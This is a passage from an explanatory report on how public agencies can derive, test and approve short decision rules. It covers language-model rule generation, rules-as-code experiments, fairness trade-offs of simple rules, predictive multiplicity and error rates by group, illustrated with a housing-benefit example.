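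One person's score is very noisy, but the average across many people is reliable if either the predicted overpayments or the estimated chances of getting a call are accurate. Statisticians call such scores *doubly robust*. The analyst calculates each person's score with models fitted to other people's records, to keep chance patterns out of the scores. Software then looks for the tree of the permitted size that selects the group with the highest total score, after subtracting the cost of calling them.

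*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that Athey and Wager can limit how far the chosen rule falls short of the best permitted rule if the records let the analyst recover the effect of the action. In the simplest case, the records must include everything that influenced both who got a call and what happened afterwards. If officials mostly phoned people who had sounded confused at the counter, and nobody recorded this, the calls would look less useful than they were. The agency could avoid the problem by choosing at random whom to phone for a few months, which would be easier to defend than releasing defendants at random.

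### Extracting rules from a black box

If an agency already has a large model that predicts well but that nobody can read, analysts can try to extract rules from it. They run the model on many claims and train a short tree to reproduce its predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. Alternatively, they can take only the cut-offs from the large model, as Babbar and colleagues do, and derive the rules from the records.

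Extraction gives the tree more examples to learn from, because the model can label claims that nobody has checked. The model may also smooth out some of the chance variation in individual outcomes, much as Dawes's formulas did with the judgements they imitated.

Analysts measure the rules by their *fidelity*, the share of new cases in which they agree with the model. Fidelity limits how far the accuracy of the two can differ. Suppose the model decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and the rules agree with it on 950. The rules decide 850 claims correctly if the model was right in all 50 disagreements, and 950 if it was wrong in all 50. Rules with 95 per cent fidelity to a model that is 90 per cent accurate are therefore between 85 and 95 per cent accurate.

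High fidelity can also mean little when the model flags few claims. If it flags 50 claims in 1,000, a rule-set that flags none has a fidelity of 95 per cent. Analysts should therefore report separately how many of the model's flags the rules reproduce.

Even perfect fidelity shows only that the rules match the model. If the housing agency's skewed files led the model to count moving against people, faithful rules will do the same. Canada's 99.5 per cent agreement had a similar limitation, because it measured only agreement with officers.

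Before extracting rules from a large model, an agency can check whether it needs the model by deriving short rules directly from recorded outcomes and comparing the two on new cases. Angelino and colleagues did this with records from Broward County, Florida, comparing their rule lists with COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score whose workings are secret. The rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS and matched random forests. In a case like that, extracting rules from the large model would only give the agency another set of mistakes to look for.

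## Rules written by language models

RiskSLIM, CORELS and similar programs can choose only among features an analyst has supplied. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also propose conditions that the records have no column for. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, and the models write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given Rosa's file, a language model might suggest ignoring last year's varying wages if an employer confirms in writing that the claimant's pay is now fixed.

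However, a rule drafted by a language model may have no basis in the agency's records, and it can sound equally sensible whether thousands of past claims support it or none do. With a fitted checklist, an analyst can trace every point back to a coefficient and rerun the program to get the same checklist.

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it for criteria without showing it any cases. If asked which claimants are likely to be overpaid, it might list those with irregular wages, a second job or a recent separation. Dawes found that people are good at knowing what to look for, so a list based on what people have written may contain useful features to test. But the agency would still need its own records to find out whether any of these features predict overpayments.

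Alternatively, the agency can give the model past claims with their outcomes, ask it for rules that explain the outcomes, and have software score the rules. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that adding examples to a request tends to make the model's hypotheses more correct but less novel.

An agency can also ask a model to turn a statute or policy manual into decision logic. A good draft is one that matches the law, and the model doesn't have to predict any outcomes.

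### Proposing rules and testing them on cases

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, present HypoGeniC, a program that repeatedly proposes rules and tests them. Suppose the housing agency gives it 200 past claims, including letters and notes, and half of the claims involved an overpayment. The program would work like this:

1. The language model gets a few claims with their outcomes and writes some candidate rules, such as "claimants who mention a second job are more likely to be overpaid".
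2. Software takes the next claim and selects the rules with the highest scores so far. The model uses each of these rules separately to predict the claim's outcome.
3. Software compares the predictions with the recorded outcome and updates the scores.
4. If too many of the rules were wrong, the claim goes into a pool of difficult cases.
5. Once the pool holds ten claims, the model writes new rules to explain them. Software keeps the highest-scoring rules, old or new, and continues with the next claim.

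The score of each rule is

share of claims predicted correctly + α × √(log *t* ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of claims that have tested the rule, *t* is the number of claims processed so far, and the analyst chooses α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the program has processed 50 claims. A rule that was right about 28 of 40 claims scores 0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86. Another that was right about six of ten scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91, so it ranks higher despite its lower accuracy. The second term gives new rules a fair trial before a few unlucky cases can eliminate them.

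Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on four tasks. In an artificial one, the program had to discover that customers always bought shoes that matched their shirts. Another was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do about as well as if they guessed. The other two were to pick the more popular of two headlines and the more popular of two tweets. The table shows the percentage of new cases that each method got right. The classifier is RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers retrained for each task. It gives no readable rules.

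| Task | Rules from Claude 2.1 | Rules from Mixtral | Rules from GPT-3.5 | Classifier, 200 cases | Classifier, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe colours | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake reviews | 75 | 68 | 61 | 84 | 91 |
| Headlines | 61 | 60 | 64 | 49 | 60 |
| Tweets | 62 | 63 | 61 | 51 | 62 |

The rules did better than the classifier on headlines and tweets when both were developed from at most 200 cases, but most of this advantage disappeared when the classifier was trained on 1,000. The rules may therefore be most useful to an agency with few records. Small differences in the table mean little, because each test used only 300 cases and the researchers reported HypoGeniC's best result across several settings.

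The rules lost less accuracy than the classifier when the data changed. On hotel reviews from other cities and websites, Claude's rules were still right about 75 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the classifier trained on 200 cases fell from 84 to 73 per cent. An agency whose caseload is changing might accept somewhat lower accuracy at first in return for rules that last longer.

In later tests, these programs missed many patterns. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, planted known rules in artificial data and tried six methods with four language models. On harder problems, the best combination recovered only 38.8 per cent of the planted rules. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) tested HypoGeniC with a newer model, GPT-4o, on two artificial datasets. HypoGeniC scored 52 per cent on the first and 73 per cent on the second, while a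 rival method scored 97 and 50. Success on one kind of data therefore does not reliably predict success on another. Newer models may do better. An agency could test this by planting a rule in a copy of its own records and checking whether the program finds it.

### Rules that pass the test for the wrong reason

A rule that predicts well can still mislead. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, describe a rule that an earlier method found in speeches to the US Congress. The rule treated the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign that the speaker was a Republican. But members of the majority party use the phrase most, and 95 per cent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The pattern reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

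The housing agency could make the same mistake if one office used a stock phrase in its notes and also checked more claims than other offices. The phrase would predict recorded overpayments even in claims the model had not been given, as long as they came from the same mix of offices. Analysts can catch this by testing the rule separately within each office and each year.

Sengupta and colleagues' program, ExperiGen, automates such checks. One language model proposes a rule, and a second plans a statistical test that allows for other explanations, such as which party had the majority. The first model then revises the rule based on the result. Each revision gives a coincidental pattern another chance to pass the test, so the program divides the usual significance threshold by the number of attempts, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.01 after five attempts.

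Data scientists who reviewed the accepted rules rejected fewer than 5 per cent of ExperiGen's, compared with 20 to 25 per cent of those from earlier methods. ExperiGen's developers reported these figures, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for benefit claims or visa files. If they do hold, an agency that adopted ten rules from one of the earlier methods could expect two or three to be unsound.

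Statistical checks don't deal with prejudice in the records. Zhou and colleagues warn that HypoGeniC has little protection against confirming a stereotype that the data appear to support. A language model may readily suggest that people who move often are unreliable, because it was trained on many texts that say so, and the housing agency's skewed records would seem to confirm it. Random checks are the remedy for this problem too.

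### Putting a pattern into words

The accuracy of a rule written in prose also depends on how people interpret and apply it. Zhou and colleagues had three language models apply the same rules, written by GPT-3.5, to the hotel reviews. GPT-3.5 was right 57 per cent of the time, Mixtral 62 per cent and Claude 75 per cent. Some of this gap must reflect differences in the models' ability, and the three were within two points of each other on headlines.

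The study did not test people, so it doesn't show how often officials would disagree about a phrase such as "unstable income". An agency can measure this by having several officials apply the draft separately to the same 50 files and counting the disagreements over each condition. If one condition causes most of them, the agency can replace it with more exact wording, such as "monthly wages that differ by more than a fifth". The exact version will be easier to apply consistently but may miss people whose income is unstable in some other way.

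*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only to word the rules, after another algorithm has found the patterns. People use the rules to decide when to rely on an AI system's advice. In one task, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and could see the AI's answer. The researchers first recorded how well 25 people did with and without the AI. The algorithm then searched for groups of similar photographs on which people would do better by relying on the AI more, or by ignoring it.

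To describe a group, the language model compares captions of 15 photographs inside it with captions of five outside it. Software then checks the description by finding the photograph outside the group that fits it best and the one inside that fits it worst, and the model uses both to write a new description. For a group of empty highways at night, the first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The software found a photograph of a busy city street at night, and the model eventually added that the highway was uncongested. A similar check could help an agency, since a vague condition often covers cases that its drafters never meant to include.

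The researchers taught the rules to participants in short lessons with practice photographs, feedback and a written description of each group. Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online, who judged 20 photographs each:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after lessons with written rules | 82.6% |
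| People with the AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% |

The improvement from 77.2 to 82.6 per cent was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). However, the group that had only practice and feedback, on photographs selected by a different algorithm, did nearly as well, and the 2.2-point gap between the two groups is close to its standard error of 1.9. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the lessons helped, but it can't show that the written rules were the reason.

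The lessons made no difference in a second task, in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4 per cent with lessons and 75.0 without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so participants could tell when to doubt it even without lessons.

### Turning policy manuals into decision logic

Some governments want to publish an official version of their rules that computers can process, an approach called *rules as code*. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which Georgetown University researchers published in 2025, examines whether language models can help do this. It covers two American programmes for people on low incomes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health insurance), in seven states.

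In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o the official manuals and made 19 requests about each of 12 state programmes. Some requests asked for a summary or the logic of the eligibility rules, and others described a person and asked what would determine whether she qualified. Two reviewers graded the 228 answers from 1 to 5. The answers were usually correct but left out a great deal. Average accuracy was above 4 for every programme, while average completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. Leaving out an exemption for people who can't work, for example, can do as much harm as stating a rule incorrectly.

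One answer about SNAP eligibility in Georgia received the minimum score in every category. Its criteria included being 53 to 59 years old, living with someone under 18, enrolling voluntarily in a work programme and already receiving SNAP. A caseworker who applied the last criterion would turn away every new applicant. The model had probably taken conditions for a small group from one part of the manual and presented them as conditions for everybody. The researchers found the same type of confusion in other answers.

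An agency can catch conditions the model invented by requiring a reference to the manual beside each condition in the draft, and having someone who knows the programme read the cited passage and check whom it applies to. This doesn't reveal omissions, because a missing condition has no reference to check. To find those, a reviewer has to go through the manual and look for each of its conditions in the draft. She can also apply the draft to hypothetical households whose entitlement she already knows, including some that qualify only through an exemption.

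Answers also varied with the wording of the request. When the researchers asked for a summary of Pennsylvania's SNAP policy that left out no important details, the answer scored 7 out of 15. When they asked for the same summary in 500 words or less, the answer scored 14. The difference may be partly due to the grading, since the reviewers were not experts in state policy. They gave the second answer full marks for relevance even though it included the dates when the state reissued the policy.

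An agency can test how much the drafts vary by wording the request in several ways, making each request several times, and applying all the drafts to the same invented households. If the drafts give different results for a household, someone needs to closely read the passages that caused the difference. The agency should also keep the request and the model version with the approved draft, because the same request may produce a different answer after the company updates the model.

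The Digital Benefits Network concluded that language models could help turn policy into code, but that people had to review the output and that complex rules needed repeated correction. The researchers ran these tests at universities between June 2024 and February 2025, so the error rates may be out of date. Reviewers graded the answers, and no caseworker used them to decide a claim.

### A federal department's plan to draft regulations

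There is little evidence of governments using language models to draft rules. The most prominent example is the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, railways and pipelines. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes that its reporters saw, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He said "We want good enough" about the quality of the drafts, and he wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

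The documents confirm that senior officials discussed the plan, but the evidence that anyone has carried it out is weaker. One employee who had been briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plans to use AI in this way at other agencies.

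The plan also differs from deriving rules from past cases. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed regulation, though one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Nothing in the account suggests that the department would give the model records of past cases or test its drafts against them.

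The presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing and staff to correct its mistakes. Those staff would need to know the existing law well enough to notice when a condition was missing or applied to the wrong person. Since the start of Trump's second term, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

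## What is lost when a model is reduced to a few rules

A short rule-set will cause some problems even if the agency has sound records, a sensible target and a program that finds the best possible rules of that length. The rules use the same few features for everybody, and anything else in a file counts only if an official reads it.

### The dispute over accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on RiskSLIM, CORELS and FasterRisk, is the best-known critic of the idea that readable models must be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that designers should build models people can understand, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the stronger claim that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

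The argument for simple rules is strongest for tables with a row for each case and a column for each feature, which is how agencies keep most of their records. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, most algorithms are about equally accurate on such data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones. Whether the lost predictive power matters depends on how many people the agency deals with.

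Much of the disagreement arises because researchers define "readable" differently. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, examined *generalised additive models*, which draw a separate curve for each feature and add the results. The housing agency's model might add a little risk for every £100 of income up to £1,000 and none after that. An analyst can inspect each curve, but an official would need a computer to add up the values from 40 of them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider the study strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but it is much weaker evidence about rules that fit on a page.

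*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that predicts each case from a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. On 55 datasets it was right 82.9 per cent of the time, within 0.2 per cent of the black-box model it was adapted from. An official could see which past claimants had determined Rosa's score but would have no rules to apply by hand.

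In tests, the performance lost by using a truly short model ranges from none, as with the rule lists for Broward County, to a lot, as with the four-question trees for emergency shelter in St. Louis. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network its developers describe as interpretable beat the simpler readable models on nearly every dataset they tried. Billa and colleagues caution that such comparisons can favour the new method, because the people running them are usually the ones introducing it.

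How much accuracy is lost by using a few rules probably depends on how the useful information is spread across the features. If two or three features carry most of it and the rest of the outcome is chance, a large model can't predict much better than a short one. Reoffending may be like this. If the outcome depends on combinations of many features, a short model will miss some of those combinations. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that extending decision trees to capture more makes them more accurate but harder to read.

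An agency can't easily tell in advance which situation it is in. Billa and colleagues compared seven readable methods, including logistic regression and optimal trees, on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. No method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would perform best. They included no black boxes, so the study doesn't measure the difference in accuracy between black boxes and readable methods. The results suggest that an agency that has tried only one kind of short rule-set shouldn't conclude that short rules are inaccurate.

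Accuracy on stored records also doesn't measure how well officials catch errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that messy data and complicated models together lead to worse decisions in practice. If a clerk types a claimant's income as £100 instead of £1,000, an official applying a three-line rule may notice why the result looks odd, but one given a score of 0.71 probably won't. This is plausible, but it would take a trial with real officials to show that catching such errors makes up for a loss of accuracy.

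### Why a simpler rule can be less fair

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that under certain conditions every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group. A short rule can therefore be less fair than a complex one, though people often expect the opposite because anyone can check a short rule.

In their model, an agency ranks applicants and accepts them from the top until it runs out of places. Accuracy is the average quality of the people it accepts, and equity is the share of them who belong to the disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts people into cells by looking at some features and ignoring others, and everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as a score. The leaves of a decision tree are cells of this kind. The main assumptions are:

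- Two people with identical features have the same quality, whichever group they belong to.
- The higher the quality, the smaller the disadvantaged group's share of the people at that level.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.

Suppose the housing agency can pay 60 claims immediately and must check the rest. A claim is more likely to be correct if the claimant has steady wages, and more likely still if her employer has confirmed her pay in a letter. Refugees are less likely than settled tenants to have both.

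| | Settled tenants | Refugees | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages and a letter | 50 | 20 | 95% |
| Steady wages only | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Letter only | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Neither | 12 | 40 | 40% |

The agency's rule uses wages and ignores the letter. It therefore ranks all 100 claimants with steady wages equally, and the agency picks 60 of them by lottery. On average, 89 per cent of the claims it pays are correct and 24 go to refugees.

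The agency could do better by first paying the 20 refugees who have both steady wages and a letter, then drawing the other 40 from the remaining 80 people with steady wages. This raises the share of correct claims to 90 per cent and the number of refugees paid to 30. Both improve because the simple rule had given these 20 refugees the average score of a cell that included less reliable claims. The general proof shows that a change like this is always possible. It moves strong members of the disadvantaged group up the ranking, weak members of the other group down, or both.

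Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is that simplifying a rule can give an agency an incentive to use group membership. Suppose the agency still ignores letters but knows who is a refugee. Among people with steady wages, 92 per cent of settled tenants' claims are correct, compared with 85 per cent of refugees' claims. An agency that cared only about accuracy would fill all 60 places with settled tenants. Yet a refugee with steady wages and a letter is as reliable as a settled tenant with both. Being a refugee predicts errors only because refugees are less likely to have letters. If the rule included letters, the agency would gain no accuracy by asking who was a refugee.

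| What the rule uses | Correct claims among the 60 | Refugees among the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, with ties drawn by lot | 89% | 24 |
| Wages, but refugees with a letter go first | 90% | 30 |
| Wages and refugee status | 92% | 0 |
| Wages and letters, with refugees first in a tie | 95% | 20 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" policies, which bar employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the policies took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

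A strict limit on the number of features can make the incentive even stronger. Suppose people qualify for a job if they have at least two of three certificates. They belong to two groups of equal size, and the probability of having each certificate is 90 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. Of the people who hold a given certificate, 91 per cent qualify, compared with 97 per cent of the first group. A program allowed only one feature would therefore use group membership, even though it is not a requirement for the job.

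### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that some other rule is both more accurate and fairer than the simple one. The most accurate rule may not be the fairest. In the housing example, using both wages and letters raises the share of correct claims to 95 per cent but lowers the number of refugees from 24 to 20. The rule that improves both accuracy and fairness gives refugees priority over settled tenants with the same wages and letter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that such a rule may be illegal, and argue that lawmakers should know what is lost by prohibiting it.

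The gain may also be small or depend on the number of places. In the housing example, it is one percentage point with 60 places. With 100 places, there would be no gain, because the agency would pay everyone with steady wages under either rule.

The assumption about disadvantage is also strong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which one group is worse on average but over-represented among the very best applicants, and no other rule improves on a particular simple rule in both respects. They also assume that the true quality of each kind of applicant is known. A real agency has to estimate it from limited and perhaps biased records, so a more complex rule might pick up chance patterns and do worse on new claims.

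The paper leaves open whether the results extend to linear scores, in which a weighted sum is itself the prediction. But a more general version of the theorem covers a points checklist that ignores group membership and ranks each total by its past error rate, if the other assumptions hold.

The most useful lesson for an agency may be to check which groups a feature would help before dropping it from a draft. Leaving out the letter hurts refugees who have one, because they lose their best chance to show that they are more reliable than their wages suggest. Dropping a feature can also protect people, as when Jung and colleagues left out unstable housing, which only ever counted against a defendant.

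### Many rule-sets that fit equally well

Shortening a model also leaves an agency with many drafts that are about equally accurate. For example, one set of housing rules might check anyone who has been overpaid before and make 160 mistakes in 1,000 claims, while another checks anyone who has varying wages and moved in the past year and makes 162. The choice between them affects which claimants wait for their money, but with a slightly different sample of past claims, the second set might have made fewer mistakes.

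Such drafts form the Rashomon set, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that finds every tree whose GOSDT score is within a chosen percentage of the best. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a margin of 15 per cent, TreeFARMS found about a trillion trees for the Broward County records.

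To test the effect of missing records, researchers took survey data about restaurant vouchers and removed 1 per cent of the records, all from people who often ate at expensive restaurants. Decision trees that had scored well usually still did, but the best tree could change. An agency that reran its program on slightly different files might therefore get a different page of rules with almost the same accuracy.

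Xin and colleagues prove a limit on this instability. If an agency removes a share *k* of its records, the new best tree will be among the old trees within a margin of

2*k* ÷ best score

of the old best. If the best tree scores 0.20 and the agency removes 1 per cent of its records, the margin is 10 per cent. Analysts could therefore list all the trees within that margin and know that the list includes whichever tree would have come out best without those records.

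### How often near-equal rules disagree about a person

Two equally accurate rule-sets can make the same mistakes, in which case the choice between them affects nobody, or they can make different ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures in two ways how much predictions differ between models of nearly equal accuracy. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one near-equal model gives the opposite prediction from the best model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the agency switched from the best model to a single near-equal one.

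"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" used eight sets of American criminal justice records and counted a model as near-equal if its error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Depending on the records, between 4 and 53 per cent of people would get a different prediction from at least one near-equal model than from the best one. In the Broward County records on rearrest for any crime, that share was 44 per cent, and switching to a single near-equal model could change up to 17 per cent of predictions. The share could also differ by race. For rearrest for violent crime in the same county, it was 72.9 per cent among Black defendants and 37.2 per cent among white defendants.

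These are worst-case figures, because the search covered every possible set of weights for about 20 features, including many that no analyst would have chosen. When Marx and colleagues compared 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different penalties, ambiguity in the records on rearrest for any crime fell to 10 per cent and discrepancy to 7 per cent. A checklist with five features and small whole-number points has fewer possible variants, so its ambiguity may also be lower, but an agency would have to measure it to find out.

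The more accurate the best model is, the less a rival of similar accuracy can disagree with it. Two yes-or-no predictions can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which the models disagree is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the margin by which the rival's error rate may exceed it. If the best model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the limit is 11 per cent. The best models in the criminal justice records were wrong about a third of the time, so the limit there is about two-thirds of cases plus the margin.

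Models that agree on every yes-or-no answer can still give very different risk estimates for the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives the example of a person whose estimated risk is 9.3 per cent under one model and 40 per cent under another. If an agency prints a percentage beside each score, officials could therefore form quite different impressions of the same claimant depending on which model the agency adopted.

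### Arbitrary choice or useful freedom

Daniel could reasonably object that the agency delayed his payment under one rule-set when another was nearly as good. Two fewer mistakes in 1,000 is a poor justification for the choice if the other rule-set might make fewer mistakes on a new sample. Marx and colleagues think people in his position should have a say in which model the agency selects and be able to contest the result. They suggest that agencies consider giving such people the favourable prediction, or not using the model.

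Xin and colleagues see having so many good rule-sets as an opportunity. Officials can look through them for one that is fair, easy to calculate or consistent with what they know about the work, instead of accepting the single rule-set that a program returns. If the housing agency finds an equally accurate rule-set that doesn't count moving house, it can no longer claim that accuracy required counting it. Having this choice could matter a great deal to an agency whose best-scoring draft contains something unlawful.

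The two positions are partly compatible. An agency that picks the rule-set with the smallest gap between groups can give Daniel a reason for its choice, and Marx and colleagues support choosing this way when the second goal is genuine. But a second goal may not narrow the choice to one model. When they used the gap in accuracy between Black defendants and others to choose among the near-equal models for Broward County, 102 models were still nearly tied. An agency could also misuse this freedom, for example by choosing the draft that delays payments to people who seldom complain, and truthfully report that no other draft was more accurate.

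With so many candidates, one may look fairest partly by chance in the records used to compare them. The agency should therefore check its choice on other records.

A practical compromise is to compare several good rule-sets before approving one and find the kinds of claimant they treat differently. The housing agency could then add a line that pays these people at once, and officials would still have a single page to apply. If the rule-sets give different results for almost half of all claimants, however, the agency's records are of little use for deciding those claims, and it may be better to leave them to officials' judgement.

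### People on either side of a cut-off

Income bands create the same kind of jump as the age bands in the bail checklist. Suppose the risk of an overpayment rises steadily from 10 per cent at a monthly income of £500 to 20 per cent at £1,500, and claimants are spread evenly across that range. A rule with one cut-off at £1,000 in effect assigns a risk of 12.5 per cent to everyone below it and 17.5 per cent to everyone above it. The rule therefore separates claimants on £990 and £1,010 by five percentage points, although their risks differ by only 0.2 points. It also ignores a difference of almost five points between claimants on £1,010 and £1,500.

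Four equal bands would halve each jump to 2.5 points, but they would make the page longer and leave fewer records to estimate the risk in each band.

A smooth model would still have this problem, because a yes-or-no decision needs a threshold. But the difference between £990 and £1,010 would change the decision only for claimants whose other features put them almost exactly at that threshold. Under the banded rule, it can change the decision for anyone within about five points of the threshold. The banded rule also makes small errors more serious, since a clerk who records £990 as £1,010 may move a claimant into another band. Claimants who know the cut-off might ask an employer to move a shift to the following month to stay below it.

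The agency could let an official decide from the whole file whenever a single point would change the result. This helps people close to the threshold, but it creates a new boundary between those who are one point away and those who are two. On a checklist with only six or seven possible totals, a large share of claims could also fall within one point of the threshold, and the agency would then lose much of the time savings and consistency it wanted from the rules.

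### Circumstances that no short list mentions

Programs that penalise complexity tend to leave out small groups, such as the housing agency's foster carers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the omitted divisions may contain real information.

The loss barely changes the accuracy figure. If the housing agency's rule-set were wrong about all 40 foster carers, its accuracy on 50,000 claims would fall by only 0.08 percentage points, so analysts comparing drafts would have no reason to notice.

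Many claimants may have some unusual circumstance, even if each circumstance is rare. Suppose 200 circumstances could make the rules misleading, such as fostering a child, receiving back pay after a strike or living in temporary accommodation after a fire. If each independently affects one claimant in 1,000, about 18 per cent of claimants have at least one. A list with a rule for every circumstance would be long, and the agency would have too few records to learn most of those rules.

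Agencies can take some cases out before applying the rules, as Canada's software does with visa applications that have a complicating feature. Experienced staff can name many of these exceptions without any data, and agencies can ask about them directly on the claim form. They can also ask claimants whether anything unusual has affected their income in the past year. Somebody then has to read the answers, and officials must be free to depart from the rules when they find a good reason.

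## Testing, approving and revising a rule-set

Before officials use a draft rule-set, the agency needs to know how often it will be wrong on new cases and whom those errors will affect. It needs this evidence for short rule-sets as much as for long ones. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, warns that simple algorithms can affect citizens just as seriously as complicated ones.

### Testing on new records

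A rule-set nearly always performs better on the records it was derived from than on others, because it has fitted some chance patterns in them. Analysts therefore test it on records they have set aside, called *held-out data*. Jung and colleagues randomly divided their 165,000 bail cases into three roughly equal parts. They derived the rules from one part, trained a separate model on another to fill in unobserved outcomes, and used the last to estimate the rules' effects.

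If the housing agency compares 40 drafts on the same held-out claims, the best draft's lead will be partly luck. The agency should therefore set aside a second group of claims and use it only to test the final draft.

A random split is also an easier test than real use, because the held-out claims come from the same years as the rest. A harder test is to derive the rules from claims up to 2023, for example, and test them on claims from 2024. If the draft gets 16 per cent of claims wrong in a random split and 21 per cent wrong in the later year, the higher figure is the better estimate of the error rate officials will see. But recent records can make a draft look more accurate than it is if overpayments take a year or more to be discovered, so the agency should leave out claims that are too new to judge.

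### Error rates by group

A draft with good overall accuracy can still do badly for one group, and whether it appears to do so depends on the measure. The city of Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

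| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures look worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch. Both can be true because, judging by the figures, 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure, and narrowing one gap often widens another.

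Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. That share was 29 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants. But among people who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because a larger proportion of non-Dutch applicants did need investigating. An agency should publish several measures and explain which one it is trying to equalise.

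Privacy law may prevent an agency from holding the group data it needs for these calculations. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the Dutch Executive Agency for Education on an *unsupervised* tool, which looks for signs of bias without data on who belongs to which group. Such a tool can find people whom an algorithm treats differently, but someone still has to work out who they are and whether the difference is justified.

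### Estimating the results of decisions nobody took

If a draft rule-set would have released a defendant whom the judge detained, analysts have to estimate what would have happened after release. They can do this in several ways, and the agency should state the assumptions behind each estimate.

The *outcome model* that Jung and colleagues used predicts what would have happened if the judge had made the other decision. They illustrate it with five invented defendants. The rule and the judge agree about three of them, one of whom missed a court date. The judge released the fourth, but the rule would set bail, and the model estimates a 70 per cent chance that he would then miss court. The judge set bail for the fifth, but the rule would release him, and the model estimates a 30 per cent chance that he would then miss court. The estimated rate of missed dates under the rule is therefore (1 +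 0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 5, or 40 per cent.

This assumes that released and detained defendants with the same recorded facts are alike, an assumption statisticians call *ignorability*. To make it more plausible, the researchers gave the outcome model everything in the records, including race, which they had kept out of the rules. An evaluation has to account for anything that may have influenced the judges, even if the law would forbid a rule based on it.

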